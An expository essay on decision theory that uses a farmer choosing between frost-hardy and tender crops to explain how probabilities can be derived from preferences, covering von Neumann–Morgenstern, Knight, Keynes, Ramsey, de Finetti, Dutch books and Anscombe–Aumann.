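# Expected utility without given probabilities: when a decision maker's model of the world counts as probabilistic belief

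## Expected utility with given probabilities, and what is missing without them

Expected utility theory is an account of choice among options with uncertain outcomes. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how good the person choosing finds it. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The better option is the one with the higher expected utility. In the best-known form of the theory, the probabilities are given, as they are for a fair die or a raffle with a known number of tickets. Few other decisions come with probabilities. Someone deciding where to live, whether to go to court or what to plant usually has some understanding of how things work, but no given probabilities. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have disagreed for a century about whether such an understanding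 can supply the probabilities, and how.

The example is a farmer choosing between two crops for her one field. The hardy crop yields a harvest worth 60 whatever the weather. The tender crop yields a harvest worth 100 if there is no spring frost and nothing if there is one.

| | Frost | No frost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant the hardy crop | 60 | 60 |
| Plant the tender crop | 0 | 100 |

The columns are states of the world. A state is one complete way the uncertain facts relevant to the decision could turn out, and an event is a set of states. If the table had a separate state for each night on which a frost might come, "a frost in April" would be an event. The rows are acts. An act is an option, described by the outcome it yields in each state, and an outcome is whatever the person ends up with and cares about. Planting the hardy crop is a constant act because its outcome is the same in every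 state.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also requires that exactly one state obtains, that no state rules out any of the acts, and that the states lie outside the decision maker's control. If the farmer could keep frost off the field with heaters, "frost on the field" would no longer qualify as a state, and she would have to use its cause, the air temperature in the valley, instead.

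Suppose now that the chance of frost is given as part of the problem, and is 0.3. Planting the tender crop is then a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with a stated probability for each. It yields 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. The hardy crop is worth 60, so the tender crop is the better choice. For any chance of frost p, the tender crop is worth 100 × (1 − p), which equals 60 when p is 0.4. She should therefore plant the tender crop if p is below 0.4 and the hardy crop if it is above.

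### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The number 60 in this calculation and the rule of multiplying and adding both need justification. In the early 1940s most economists held that only the order of a person's preferences meant anything, but order alone does not determine which crop the farmer should choose. If the hardy harvest were worth 80 instead of 60, the farmer would still rank the three outcomes the same way, but the hardy crop would now be better than the tender crop, whose expected utility is 70.

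The standard defence comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which uses choices between lotteries to measure the strength of preferences. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The utility of an outcome in between is the probability at which the person is indifferent between having it for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. So when the farmer values the hardy harvest at 60 on a scale of 100, she finds it exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of a full tender harvest and a 0.4 chance of ruin. Her choice switches when the chance of frost is 0.4 because planting the tender crop then gives her exactly that lottery.

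The theorem gives the conditions under which such numbers exist for all of a person's preferences at once. Textbooks now state these conditions as four axioms. Let L, M and N be lotteries, and let "pL + (1 − p)N" stand for the lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.

- Completeness: for any L and M, the person prefers L, prefers M, or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, she finds L at least as good as N.
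- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M.
- Independence: she finds L at least as good as M exactly when she finds pL + (1 − p)N at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N, whatever N is and for every p above 0.

If and only if her preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u on outcomes such that she ranks every lottery by

U(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

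where x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes of L and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities. The function u is unique up to scale and zero point: one may multiply all the utilities by a positive number and add a constant, as in changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and nothing else. Doubling the farmer's utilities and adding 5 turns 0, 60 and 100 into 5, 125 and 205. At a frost chance of 0.3 the tender crop is then worth 145 against 125, and the choice still turns at 0.4. Squaring the utilities would preserve their order too, but it would move the turning point to 0.64. The farmer would then plant the tender crop at a frost chance of 0.5, which her actual preferences forbid.

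Independence is the axiom that justifies multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether a flood strikes the field. If it does, both crops are lost and a relief fund pays the farmer something worth 20. If it does not, she farms as before, with a 0.3 chance of frost. The tender crop now comes to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 70 = 45 and the hardy crop to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40. The relief money adds 10 to both totals, so it cannot affect the choice, and the same would be true if it were worth 90. One possible defence of independence is that the alternatives exclude each other, as von Neumann and Morgenstern pointed out about mixtures in general. Butter can improve bread because a person can have both together, but the farmer never gets both relief money and a harvest, so neither can make the other better or worse.

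The axiom is open to objection, however. A different farmer might plant the hardy crop because it guarantees a harvest, but switch to the tender crop if a flood could wipe out either, since neither crop would then guarantee a harvest. Her choices violate the axiom, but they are not obviously foolish. People make roughly this kind of choice in the Allais paradox, named after the French economist Maurice Allais.

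For a finite number of outcomes, the proof uses the same steps as the derivation of the farmer's 60. Continuity implies that each outcome has a probability at which the person is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. Independence lets one replace each outcome in a lottery with its gamble. Every lottery then reduces to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and she prefers whichever gives the larger chance of the best. That chance is the probability-weighted sum of the utilities.

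In the book itself, von Neumann and Morgenstern grouped the axioms under three headings: ordering, ordering and combining, and the algebra of combining. They called none of them independence. They treated all equally good prospects as the same entity, so their notation already allowed swapping one prospect for an equally good one inside a mixture. They also wondered whether they had proved too much, since a person might enjoy or dislike the mere act of taking a chance. They answered that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", and that a separate utility of gambling could not be included consistently at that level of the theory. They were more doubtful about completeness. They granted that a person may be unable to say which of two prospects she prefers, and thought that a theory without the axiom would be possible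 but would replace the single number with a list of numbers.

### Probabilities as inputs

The axioms concern lotteries, in which each outcome already has a probability. The theorem applies to planting the tender crop only after somebody has replaced the events "no frost" and "frost" with the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3.

Two farmers have the same utilities but different almanacs. One almanac gives the chance of frost as 0.3, so its owner plants the tender crop. The other gives 0.5, so its owner plants the hardy crop, which then has an expected utility of 60, against 50 for the tender one. Both farmers satisfy every axiom, and they still would if frost actually came nine years in ten. The theorem is about how a person ranks lotteries, and a lottery with the wrong probability of frost is as valid as one with the right probability. The theorem therefore provides no way to find that probability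 or detect a mistake in it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the farmer's problem themselves. In a footnote on things that a Robinson Crusoe cannot control, they gave the weather in agriculture as their example and called such factors "purely statistical phenomena". They wrote that one deals with these factors by determining the probabilities and taking the mathematical expectation. A few pages later, in discussing lotteries, they asked their imaginary person to compare combinations of events "with stated probabilities" and referred the reader back to the agricultural example.

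They interpreted probability as "frequency in long runs", which they considered the simplest course. They acknowledged that many people regard probability as subjective, more or less an estimate, but replied that this would not serve their purpose, because they meant to use probability to construct a numerical utility. The farmer's case illustrates the difficulty they were avoiding. Her utility of 60 for the hardy harvest rests on her indifference between that harvest and a lottery with a 0.6 chance of the best outcome. If she privately treats a stated 0.6 as 0.5, the harvest is actually worth 50 to her, so nobody can measure her utilities without first measuring her beliefs.

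The frequency reading of probability gives expected utility a sound foundation, but it requires a sequence of outcomes from which to take the frequencies. Hu (2009), in *Expected utility theory from the frequentist perspective*, replaced lotteries with infinite sequences of outcomes in which each outcome has a limiting relative frequency. He showed that three axioms about preferences among such sequences exactly translate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A farmer planting once in a valley with no records has no such sequence to use.

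In another footnote, for readers who objected to interpreting probabilities as frequencies, von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that probability and preference "can be axiomatized together". They said this would also lead to a satisfactory numerical utility, which they would discuss on another occasion. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a system of that kind, deriving both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

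Von Neumann and Morgenstern also refused to attach statistical probabilities to one sort of uncertainty, namely what other people will do. If the farmer's neighbours all plant the tender crop, its price will fall. Unlike the weather, the neighbours choose by their own principles and consider what she may choose, so von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that uncertainty about their choices called for the theory of games rather than a frequency.

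### The farmer without the 0.3

Now suppose the farmer has just moved to the valley and has no almanac to give her a probability. She has a mental model, which is a representation of what could happen and how her actions lead to outcomes, with or without numbers. Her model is that cold air settles in the valley on clear, still nights. It is a good model. She can use it to explain why the field by the stream freezes when the slope above does not, and to guess from the evening sky what is coming. But she cannot use it to compute an expected utility, because three things are missing.

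She has no list of states. Whoever set the problem supplied the two columns of the table. Her model describes cloud, wind and the movement of air, and it does not settle whether she should distinguish two kinds of spring or twenty, or whether a light frost counts as a frost.

She also lacks a map from acts to outcomes, which would specify what each crop yields in each state. A model of cold air does not imply that frost destroys the tender crop, because that is a claim about plants. If an early frost does no harm but a late one kills the blossom, then "frost" and "plant the tender crop" do not determine the harvest, and the 0 in the table is unjustified.

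Even with the table restored, the farmer would lack weights on the states. Her model predicts that cold air will settle if the night is clear and still, but not how strongly to expect such a night during the weeks when the crop is vulnerable. She only needs to know whether the chance of frost is above or below 0.4, but she can't get even that from the model as it stands. She also can't avoid the need for weights by finding an act that is better in every state, since the hardy crop is better with frost and the tender crop is better without it.

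Without given probabilities for the weather, she still has her utilities. She can still compare the hardy harvest with a draw from an urn that holds 60 winning balls in 100, so the utilities of 60 and 100 keep their meaning. But she has lost the link between the weather and any such urn.

### Knight and Keynes

The classic name for her predicament is "uncertainty", from the American economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics of past experience. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they don't know this, usually because the situation is so nearly unique that it can't be grouped with others. Frost is an uncertainty for the newcomer, but it would be a risk if she had fifty years of records from the valley.

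Knight used the distinction in his theory of profit. If a hundred farmers in separate places each face a known 0.3 chance of losing their crop to frost, about thirty will lose it in a typical year, and by pooling their losses they can turn them into a fixed cost like rent. Knight concluded that a measurable uncertainty is in effect no uncertainty at all, and that profit and loss come from uncertainties that nobody can treat in this way.

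Knight allowed that people can have probabilities under uncertainty, though later writers often take him to have denied it. When only a single case is at stake, he wrote, "there is no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty". On his account, a person expresses her opinion as so many successes in so many trials and feels about it as she would about any other chance. He even offered "subjective probability" as another name for uncertainty. The farmer may therefore have a number, in Knight's view, but she has no way to check it or to pool it with others.

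Knight also came close to describing a mental model. He held that conscious action rests on inferring what the future would be without our interference and how our action would change it. These two inferences correspond fairly well to the farmer's states and to her map from acts to outcomes. Both are fallible, so people act on opinion, with neither full knowledge nor total ignorance.

In *The General Theory of Employment*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1937) gave examples of what he meant by uncertainty: the prospect of a European war, the price of copper or the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the place of private owners of wealth in the society of 1970. On these matters, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". He did not count roulette as uncertain in this sense, and he considered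 life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather only moderately so. By that standard, the frost is a mild case. If the farmer had been considering an orchard, whose worth depends on the price of fruit twenty years from now, she would have faced the kind of uncertainty Keynes meant.

Yet Keynes immediately added that the need to act makes people behave exactly as if they had multiplied each prospective advantage by its probability and were ready to add the results. He thought they do this by following conventions. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than experience warrants, they take current prices as a correct summary of future prospects, and they copy what others do. Such judgments are liable to change suddenly and violently because they have so little basis.

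### Has, should have, may be said to have

These passages mix three claims. Keynes's remark about the price of copper concerns what the evidence supports. Knight's remark about the single case concerns what a person thinks. The claim that people behave as if they had done the sum describes their conduct as an observer sees it. So we can ask separately whether the farmer has weights on frost and no frost, whether she should have them, and whether an observer may ascribe them to her.

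The answers can differ. A farmer who feels certain, because of a dream, that there will be no frost has a weight for frost but should have a different one. Another has fifty years of records that she has never read. Perhaps she should put the chance of frost near the recorded frequency, but so far she has no opinion about it. A third plants what her grandmother planted and has never considered how likely frost is. Her choices over many seasons may still fit a weight of 0.2 so well that an observer who assumed it would predict them correctly.

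The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three uses of expected utility theory that correspond roughly to these questions. The theory can be used to describe how people decide, to prescribe how they should decide, or to predict their choices without modelling the mental process behind them. Evidence about one use may not apply to another. People's choices depart from the theory in many real situations, but that does not settle whether they ought to follow it. Even perfect predictions would not prove that anyone mentally represents probabilities.

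A single observed choice supports only a weak conclusion about the farmer's probabilities. If she plants the tender crop, maximizes expected utility, and the values 60 and 100 are right, then her weight on frost, p, is at most 0.4. Now suppose the price of the hardy crop rises until its harvest is worth 75 to her, and she switches. The tender crop's expected utility, 100 × (1 − p), must then lie between 60 and 75, so p lies between 0.25 and 0.4. Further price changes would narrow the interval, provided her view of the weather stayed the same while the prices changed.

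## Measuring belief with bets and known chances

Changing the price of the hardy crop narrows the range for the farmer's weight on frost only if the observer already knows her utilities, which the observer must also infer from her choices. If she plants the tender crop, she may think frost is unlikely, or she may want a full harvest enough to risk frost. An observer who sees only that choice can't tell which explanation is right.

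Three classic methods separate belief from utility. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey measured utility first, using a proposition that the person considers equally likely to be true or false. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti offered bets in money and took the value of money as given. The statistician Frank Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann compared uncertain events with random draws whose chances are known.

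### Ramsey's method

In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) proposed that the strength of a belief is the extent to which the person is prepared to act on it. He rejected the idea that it is the intensity of a feeling, because people often have almost no feeling about the things they believe most firmly and take for granted. A belief's strength depends on what the person would do in suitable circumstances, even if she never has occasion to act, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it.

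His first illustration is of a walker at a crossroads, and it involves no bet. The walker takes the road he thinks is probably right, then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is of the road, the shorter the detour he will make to ask. Suppose he values reaching the right place at 100, reaching the wrong one at 0, and the longest detour he would make at −20. Asking gives him 100 − 20 = 80 for certain, and walking on has an expected value of 100p, where p is his degree of belief that the road is right. At the longest detour he would make, the two are equal, so p is 0.8.

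This calculation assumes that the walker maximizes expected value. Ramsey openly adopted that assumption as a psychological theory. He knew that psychologists had discarded it, but he thought it was nearly true for deliberate choices, and he compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which people still find useful although they know it is false. The calculation also assumes the values 100, 0 and 20, and Ramsey still had to show where such numbers come from.

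For that he needed a proposition that does not matter to the person in itself. He called a proposition *ethically neutral* if two possible worlds that differ only in its truth are always equally valuable to her. (The word "ethically" refers here to what she wants and has nothing to do with morality.) Take the proposition that the churchyard wall contains an even number of stones, and offer the farmer a choice between two options:

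- a full tender harvest if the number is even, and ruin if it is odd;
- ruin if the number is even, and a full tender harvest if it is odd.

If she thought an even number likelier she would take the first option, and if she thought an odd number likelier she would take the second. Suppose that she is indifferent, although she certainly prefers a full harvest to ruin. Let b be her degree of belief that the number is even, and let H and R be the utilities of harvest and ruin. Her indifference means that

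bH + (1 − b)R = bR + (1 − b)H,

which simplifies to (2b − 1)(H − R) = 0. Since H and R differ, b must be ½. The observer has to know that she prefers one prize to the other, but not by how much, and nobody has had to tell her a chance.

The result depends on the proposition being neutral. Suppose a full harvest is worth 100 to her if the river doesn't flood but only 80 if it does, because she can't get it to market through a flooded valley. Ruin is worth 0 either way. She will then be indifferent to swapping the prizes when 80b = 100(1 − b), which makes her degree of belief b in a flood about 0.56. An observer who treated the flood as neutral would wrongly conclude that b is ½.

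The observer can use one neutral, half-believed proposition to build a scale of utility. The observer assigns 0 to ruin and 100 to the full tender harvest, then looks for an outcome that the farmer finds exactly as good, for certain, as a gamble that gives the full harvest if the number of stones is even and ruin if it is odd. That outcome has utility 50, halfway between the two. The outcome halfway between this one and the full harvest has utility 75, and so on. Five such halvings place the hardy harvest between 59.375 and 62.5, and further halvings converge on 60. The observer can also use the proposition to test whether two differences in utility are equal. If the farmer is indifferent between "100 if even, 0 if odd" and "75 if even, 25 if odd", then the step from 75 to 100 is as large for her as the step from 0 to 25.

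The last stage turns utilities into beliefs about anything, including things she cares about. Suppose that a sure outcome with utility 70 is exactly as good to her as planting the tender crop. Ramsey defined her degree of belief in "no frost" as a ratio of differences:

(utility of the sure outcome − utility if frost) ÷ (utility if no frost − utility if frost) = (70 − 0) ÷ (100 − 0) = 0.7.

Frost does not have to be ethically neutral here, because the two outcomes of planting the tender crop already include the weather. The value of a full harvest in a spring without frost is 100, and the value of ruin in a spring with frost is 0.

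He also defined a degree of belief in one proposition *given* another. This suits the farmer's mental model, which concerns what happens on clear, still nights. Her degree of belief in frost given such a night corresponds roughly to the odds at which she would now bet on frost if the bet counted only when the night turned out clear and still. If she believes to degree 0.5 that the night will be clear and still, and to degree 0.6 in frost given that it is, her degree of belief in both must be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Ramsey warned that the 0.6 may differ from how strongly she would believe in frost after learning that the night was clear and still, because learning this might change her other beliefs.

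Ramsey derived that product rule from his axioms, along with other laws of probability, such as the law that degrees of belief in a proposition and in its negation sum to 1. He only sketched the mathematics, and Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, found a fault in it. To prove that degrees of belief are additive, Ramsey assumed that for any level of value there is a possible world at that level in which a given proposition is true, and another in which it is false. Bradley argued that this assumption contradicts the rest of the framework. He repaired the proof by using propositions instead of complete worlds and by assuming that for any two things, there are circumstances in which the first would be exactly as good as the second, however good or bad the first is on average.

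Another difficulty is that the experimenter would need godlike powers to hand out harvests according to the number of stones in a wall. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that convincing the farmer of such powers would change the beliefs the experimenter wanted to measure. Bradley replied that the farmer need not believe in them, because one can ask which of two prospects she would prefer to be true and build the scale from her answers. This seems a fair reply, but it limits the method to people who can reflect on their preferences and report them. Bradley pointed out that recording actual choices would work equally well on earthworms, which can do neither.

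### Are there any ethically neutral propositions?

Ramsey's definition relies on a picture of the world he took from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which every state of affairs consists of simple facts, any one of which could change while all the others stayed the same. Few philosophers now accept this picture. Without it, the natural definition is that a proposition is neutral if adding its truth or falsity to any other proposition makes no difference to how good that other proposition is. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, argued that no contingent proposition passes this test. For example, the claim that a coin lands heads fails because of this second claim: either the coin lands heads and you receive $100,000, or it does not and someone kicks you in the shins. The second claim is compatible with both heads and tails, but adding "heads" makes it excellent news and adding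 "tails" makes it bad news. Anyone can construct a similar claim for the stones in the wall.

One could require a proposition to be neutral only with respect to the outcomes used as prizes. Elliott granted that this blocks the counterexample, but saw no good reason to assume that such propositions exist for every person. Bradley thought that some propositions come close enough for a theory that is already an idealization. For measuring the farmer's belief in frost, Bradley seems right, since the farmer plainly does not care about the stones. Elliott's doubt matters more if Ramsey's procedure is supposed to define degrees of belief, because someone who cared a little about every proposition would then have none.

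Elliott therefore proved a theorem that does not require neutrality, by swapping equally good prizes where Ramsey swapped identical ones. In the flood example, a full harvest is worth 100 to the farmer in a dry valley and 80 in a flooded one. Suppose a larger harvest would be worth 100 to her in a flooded valley. The observer offers her a choice between two bets. The first gives her the larger harvest if the river floods and ruin if it does not. The second gives her ruin if it floods and the ordinary full harvest if it does not. If she is indifferent, then 100b = 100(1 − b), so b is ½ even though she cares about the flood. Half-believed propositions found this way can be used to build a utility scale and measure belief, much as before.

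The theorem requires that, for any two possible worlds, there is a half-believed proposition that is true in some world exactly as good as the first and false in some world exactly as good as the second. Elliott admitted that this is contentious, because a world might have no equal in value, but expected such cases to be rare and to leave only some comparisons undefined. The resulting degrees of belief also need not obey the laws of probability. A person could satisfy all the axioms and still believe more strongly in a late frost than in a frost of any kind. One further condition makes the degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation sum to 1, and another rules out believing a proposition more strongly than something it implies, but full additivity requires much more.

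Elliott counted this freedom as an advantage, since ordinary people's beliefs probably break the laws of probability. But Ramsey wanted to show that these are laws of consistency for partial belief, and a method that can measure inconsistent beliefs is not enough to show that.

### Betting quotients and the sure loss

Ramsey gave a separate reason for obeying the laws, almost in passing. A person whose beliefs broke them "could have a book made against him by a cunning better" and would lose no matter what happened. De Finetti made betting the foundation of his account, which he published in 1937 as *La Prévision*.

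A ticket pays 1 if there is a frost and nothing otherwise. The farmer's *betting quotient* for frost is the price at which she is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. More generally, if her quotient is q, she will exchange a sure amount qS for a ticket that pays S if there is a frost, or the reverse, whatever the size of S. The method assumes that money measures what she cares about and that she must name one price for both buying and selling. The observer records this price as her degree of belief in frost, so if she trades at 0.30, her degree of belief is 0.30.

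Suppose she names 0.40 for the frost ticket and 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if there is no frost, and someone sells her both.

| | Frost | No frost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain on the frost ticket | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| Gain on the no-frost ticket | −0.70 | +0.30 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

She has paid 1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay 1. If her prices had added up to 0.90, the other party would have bought both tickets from her, so she would have received 0.90 and paid out 1.

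Similar bets guarantee her a loss if her prices for two mutually exclusive events do not add up to her price for their combination. Suppose she prices a ticket on a first frost in April at 0.10, one on a first frost in May at 0.20, and one on a first frost in either month at 0.35. She buys the third for 0.35 and sells the other two for a total of 0.30. If the first frost comes in either month, she collects 1 on the ticket she bought and owes 1 on one she sold. Otherwise no ticket pays, so she loses 0.05 in both cases.

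Such a set of bets is a *Dutch book*. The Dutch book theorem concerns a person who will buy or sell any ticket at her betting quotients. If her quotients break one of the following rules, someone can choose finitely many tickets on which she loses in every state:

- no quotient is below 0;
- an event that is certain to happen has a quotient of 1;
- if two events cannot both happen, the quotient for "one or the other" is the sum of their quotients.

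Conversely, if her quotients obey the three rules, we can treat them as probabilities, and each ticket's expected value under them equals its price. Any collection of trades therefore has an expected gain of 0. A collection that lost in every state would have a negative expected gain, so no such collection exists.

The theorem limits how her prices may fit together but does not determine the price she puts on frost. A farmer with quotients of 0.95 for frost and 0.05 for no frost is safe from a sure loss, even if frost comes to her valley once in a hundred years. Ramsey accepted that a person may have any original expectations he likes, within the limits of consistency. Premises are treated the same way in formal logic.

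The argument also should not rest entirely on the danger of losing money, because the farmer may never meet anyone who wants to exploit her, or she may notice the trap and refuse the second ticket. Ramsey's deeper objection was that such a person's choices depend on the form in which the options are offered. On this reading, the sure loss matters because it shows that she values the same thing in two ways. The two tickets together pay 1 whatever the weather, but she pays 1.10 for them even though she values a guaranteed payment of 1 at exactly 1.

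### Money, rewards and the right to refuse

Betting quotients equal degrees of belief only if money is a good measure of utility. Ramsey called the method of offering bets "fundamentally sound" but inexact, because an extra coin is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one and because some people enjoy or dislike betting. The first effect can be large. Suppose that the farmer's utility for money is the square root of what she owns, that she owns 900 coins, and that she believes in frost to degree ½. A ticket pays 1,200 coins if there is a frost. If she bought it for 500, she would end up with 1,600 or 400 coins, whose square roots are 40 and 20. The average is 30, the square root of 900, so 500 is the most she will pay. Her betting quotient is therefore 500 ÷ 1,200, or about 0.42, although her degree of belief is ½. She would pay the same for a ticket on no frost, so her two quotients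 would add up to about 0.83 instead of 1, and her beliefs would look inconsistent even though they are not.

Small stakes reduce the error. For a prize of 12 coins she would pay up to 5.99, which implies a belief of 0.499. But, as Ramsey noted, people may not bother to think about trifles. A farmer who has already planted the tender crop will also pay extra for a ticket on frost, because it pays out in the year when she is ruined. An observer who read her price as a belief would overestimate how likely she thinks frost is.

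If the stakes are already in units of what the decision maker cares about, this trouble disappears. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, worked with that case. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by pursuing numerical rewards, so the rewards come with the problem, and only the probabilities are missing. A contract in their theory lists the reward for each possible event, and a rational decision maker satisfies four axioms:

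- She finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
- A contract is acceptable exactly when its reverse, with gains and losses exchanged, is rejectable.
- Adding acceptable contracts together, or multiplying one by a positive number, yields an acceptable contract.
- A contract that cannot lose is acceptable, and a contract that loses in every event is not.

From these they proved that there is exactly one set of probabilities under which she accepts every contract with an expected reward above 0 and rejects every contract with an expected reward below 0.

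For the farmer, planting the tender crop instead of the hardy one is a contract that yields −60 if there is a frost and +40 if there is not. If p is her probability of frost, the expected reward is −60p + 40(1 − p), which is positive when p is below 0.4. Suppose she is indifferent between accepting and refusing a contract that yields −70 in a frost and +30 without one. Then −70p + 30(1 − p) = 0, so p is 0.3. On a graph with the reward in a frost on one axis and the reward without one on the other, the contracts she accepts fill one side of a straight line through the origin, and the slope of the line gives her odds.

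The axioms also exclude the Dutch book. The two overpriced weather tickets are the contracts (+0.60, −0.40) and (−0.70, +0.30). If she found both acceptable, their sum would have to be acceptable too, but it is (−0.10, −0.10), which loses in every event. Taking rewards as given matters most for the third axiom. That axiom would be unreasonable for money, since a person can sensibly accept one risk of losing half her savings and refuse to add a second.

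A remaining objection is that a person may decline to bet. The newcomer to the valley might buy the frost ticket for 0.20 or less, sell it for 0.40 or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. If she also buys the no-frost ticket for 0.60 or less and sells it for 0.80 or more, nobody can make a book against her, because she would pay at most 0.80 for both tickets and receive at least 1.20 for selling both. She is consistent but has no single betting quotient. De Finetti obtained one by requiring her to name a price at which she would either buy or sell, and Sunehag and Hutter obtained theirs from the first axiom, which requires a verdict on every contract.

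Ramsey answered that nobody can avoid betting. A traveller who sets out for the station is betting that a train will run, and staying at home would also be a choice. The farmer likewise has to plant one of two crops, but her choice reveals only whether her degree of belief is above or below 0.4. Nothing forces her to take a position on every possible ticket. Sunehag and Hutter similarly conceded that a decision maker with a single task may need no probabilities. To choose between two companies that sell equally good pizza at the same price, it is enough to think that one is more likely to deliver on time. Probabilities become unavoidable once the decision maker must handle every possible reward structure consistently. They called these probabilities implicit because the decision maker could be a person, a dog or a set of rules that contains no numerical probabilities.

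### Anscombe and Aumann's lottery tickets

It is hard to infer a person's beliefs from bets in money because the value of a coin depends on how many coins the person has. *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (Anscombe and Aumann, 1963) avoids this problem by using known chances as prizes. A person bets on a horse race, for which no probabilities are given, and the prize for backing the right horse is a spin of a roulette wheel with known probabilities. *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) describes the central idea as using objective probability as a yardstick for subjective probability.

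In the farmer's case, the weather replaces the race and an urn with 100 balls replaces the wheel. An act now assigns each state a number of winning balls.

| | Frost | No frost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act f | 20 winning balls | 80 winning balls |
| Act g | 50 winning balls | 50 winning balls |

After the spring she draws one ball, and a winning ball earns her a fixed prize. If her probability of frost is 0.3, act f gives her an overall chance of winning of 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.62, and she should prefer it to g. An observer who does not know her probability has to infer it from preferences like this one.

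The version that theorists now use, which Bastianello and Vergopoulos credit largely to the economist Peter Fishburn, has five axioms. Her ranking of acts is complete and transitive, and it satisfies continuity and independence, all as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, except that mixing now takes place state by state. An equal mixture of f and g, for instance, has 35 winning balls in case of frost and 65 otherwise. Her ranking also satisfies *monotonicity*: if the lottery that f pays is at least as good as the lottery that g pays in every state, then f is at least as good as g. And she is not indifferent among all acts. Her preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if there are a probability P on the states and a utility u on the prizes such that she ranks acts by

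U(f) = P(s₁) × E(f, s₁) + … + P(sₙ) × E(f, sₙ),

where E(f, s) is the ordinary expected utility, calculated with u, of the lottery that f pays in state s. P is unique, and u is unique up to scale and zero point.

Monotonicity is needed to derive probabilities, as the two-stage proof in HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* shows. The first stage uses only ordering, continuity and independence, and it yields a sum with one term for each state, in which every state has its own utility function. For the farmer, this is some value for what she receives in a frost plus some value for what she receives otherwise. The sum contains no probabilities, and the two functions may even disagree about which prizes are better. For example, independence allows her to prefer firewood to cider if there is a frost and cider to firewood if there is not, and then no single utility function for the prizes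 fits both states.

Monotonicity rules this out. If she prefers firewood to cider when she receives it in any weather, then exchanging cider for firewood in one column can never make an act worse. The same holds for all lotteries, so both columns must rank them in the same order, unless she ignores one of the states altogether. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike differ only in scale and zero point. The zero points do not affect her choices, so only the difference in scale matters. Suppose that replacing the worst prize with the best one in the frost column adds 30 to the total, and doing so in the other column adds 70. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.3 and 0.7, which are the probabilities in the theorem. This calculation assumes that the whole difference in scale comes from belief, but it could also come from state-dependent utility,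 in which a prize is worth more in some states than in others.

In the original paper, Anscombe and Aumann used two sets of preferences, one over roulette lotteries with ordinary prizes and one over roulette lotteries whose prizes were bets on the race. They assumed expected utility for each, and linked the two by assuming monotonicity and that the person does not care whether the wheel or the race comes first. Ferreira (1972), in *On Subjective Probability and Expected Utilities*, extended this version to any number of states. Ferreira thought it less elegant than Fishburn's single ranking but better at showing how the subjective probabilities arise.

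### Finding a matching probability

Their definition of subjective probability also provides a way to measure it. An observer offers the farmer a prize whose value to her does not depend on the weather. She can choose to receive it either if there is a frost or if she draws a winning ball from the urn of 100. The observer varies the number of winning balls until she is indifferent between the two. She prefers the urn when it has 50, 37 or 31 winning balls, and prefers to bet on frost when it has 25, 28 or 29. She is indifferent at 30, so her *matching probability* for frost is 0.30.

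Her utilities have no effect on the result. Let B be the utility of the prize and W the utility of going without. Indifference at 30 balls means that

pB + (1 − p)W = 0.30B + 0.70W,

and since B is greater than W, p must be 0.30. The prize could be a coin or a cow, and she could be rich or poor. De Finetti's method needed money to be worth the same at every level of wealth, and Ramsey had to build a whole scale of utility before he could measure a belief about frost. Here the observer needs only a prize that she would rather have than not.

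Bastianello and Vergopoulos reduced the theory to bets of this kind, with one prize and no utility function, and suggested that experimenters could use it to elicit probabilities. Their result rests mainly on a rich supply of events with known chances and two axioms, independence and dominance. Suppose the farmer is indifferent between a bet on frost and a bet on 30 winning balls. Under independence, she must also be indifferent between "frost, and a fair coin lands heads" and "a winning ball, and the coin lands heads", and she must remain so if both bets gain the same extra way of winning when the coin lands tails. Under dominance, two bets are equally good if they are equally good in every state of the weather. Together, the two axioms amount to treating the frost and the urn as independent.

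The procedure shows only that the farmer finds frost as likely as drawing one of 30 particular balls from the urn. To call this probability 0.30, the observer must assume that she considers each ball equally likely to be drawn. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's worry about a person who privately treats a stated 0.6 as 0.5 also applies here. The observer can partly check the assumption by changing which 30 balls win and seeing whether she minds, much as Ramsey swapped the prizes.

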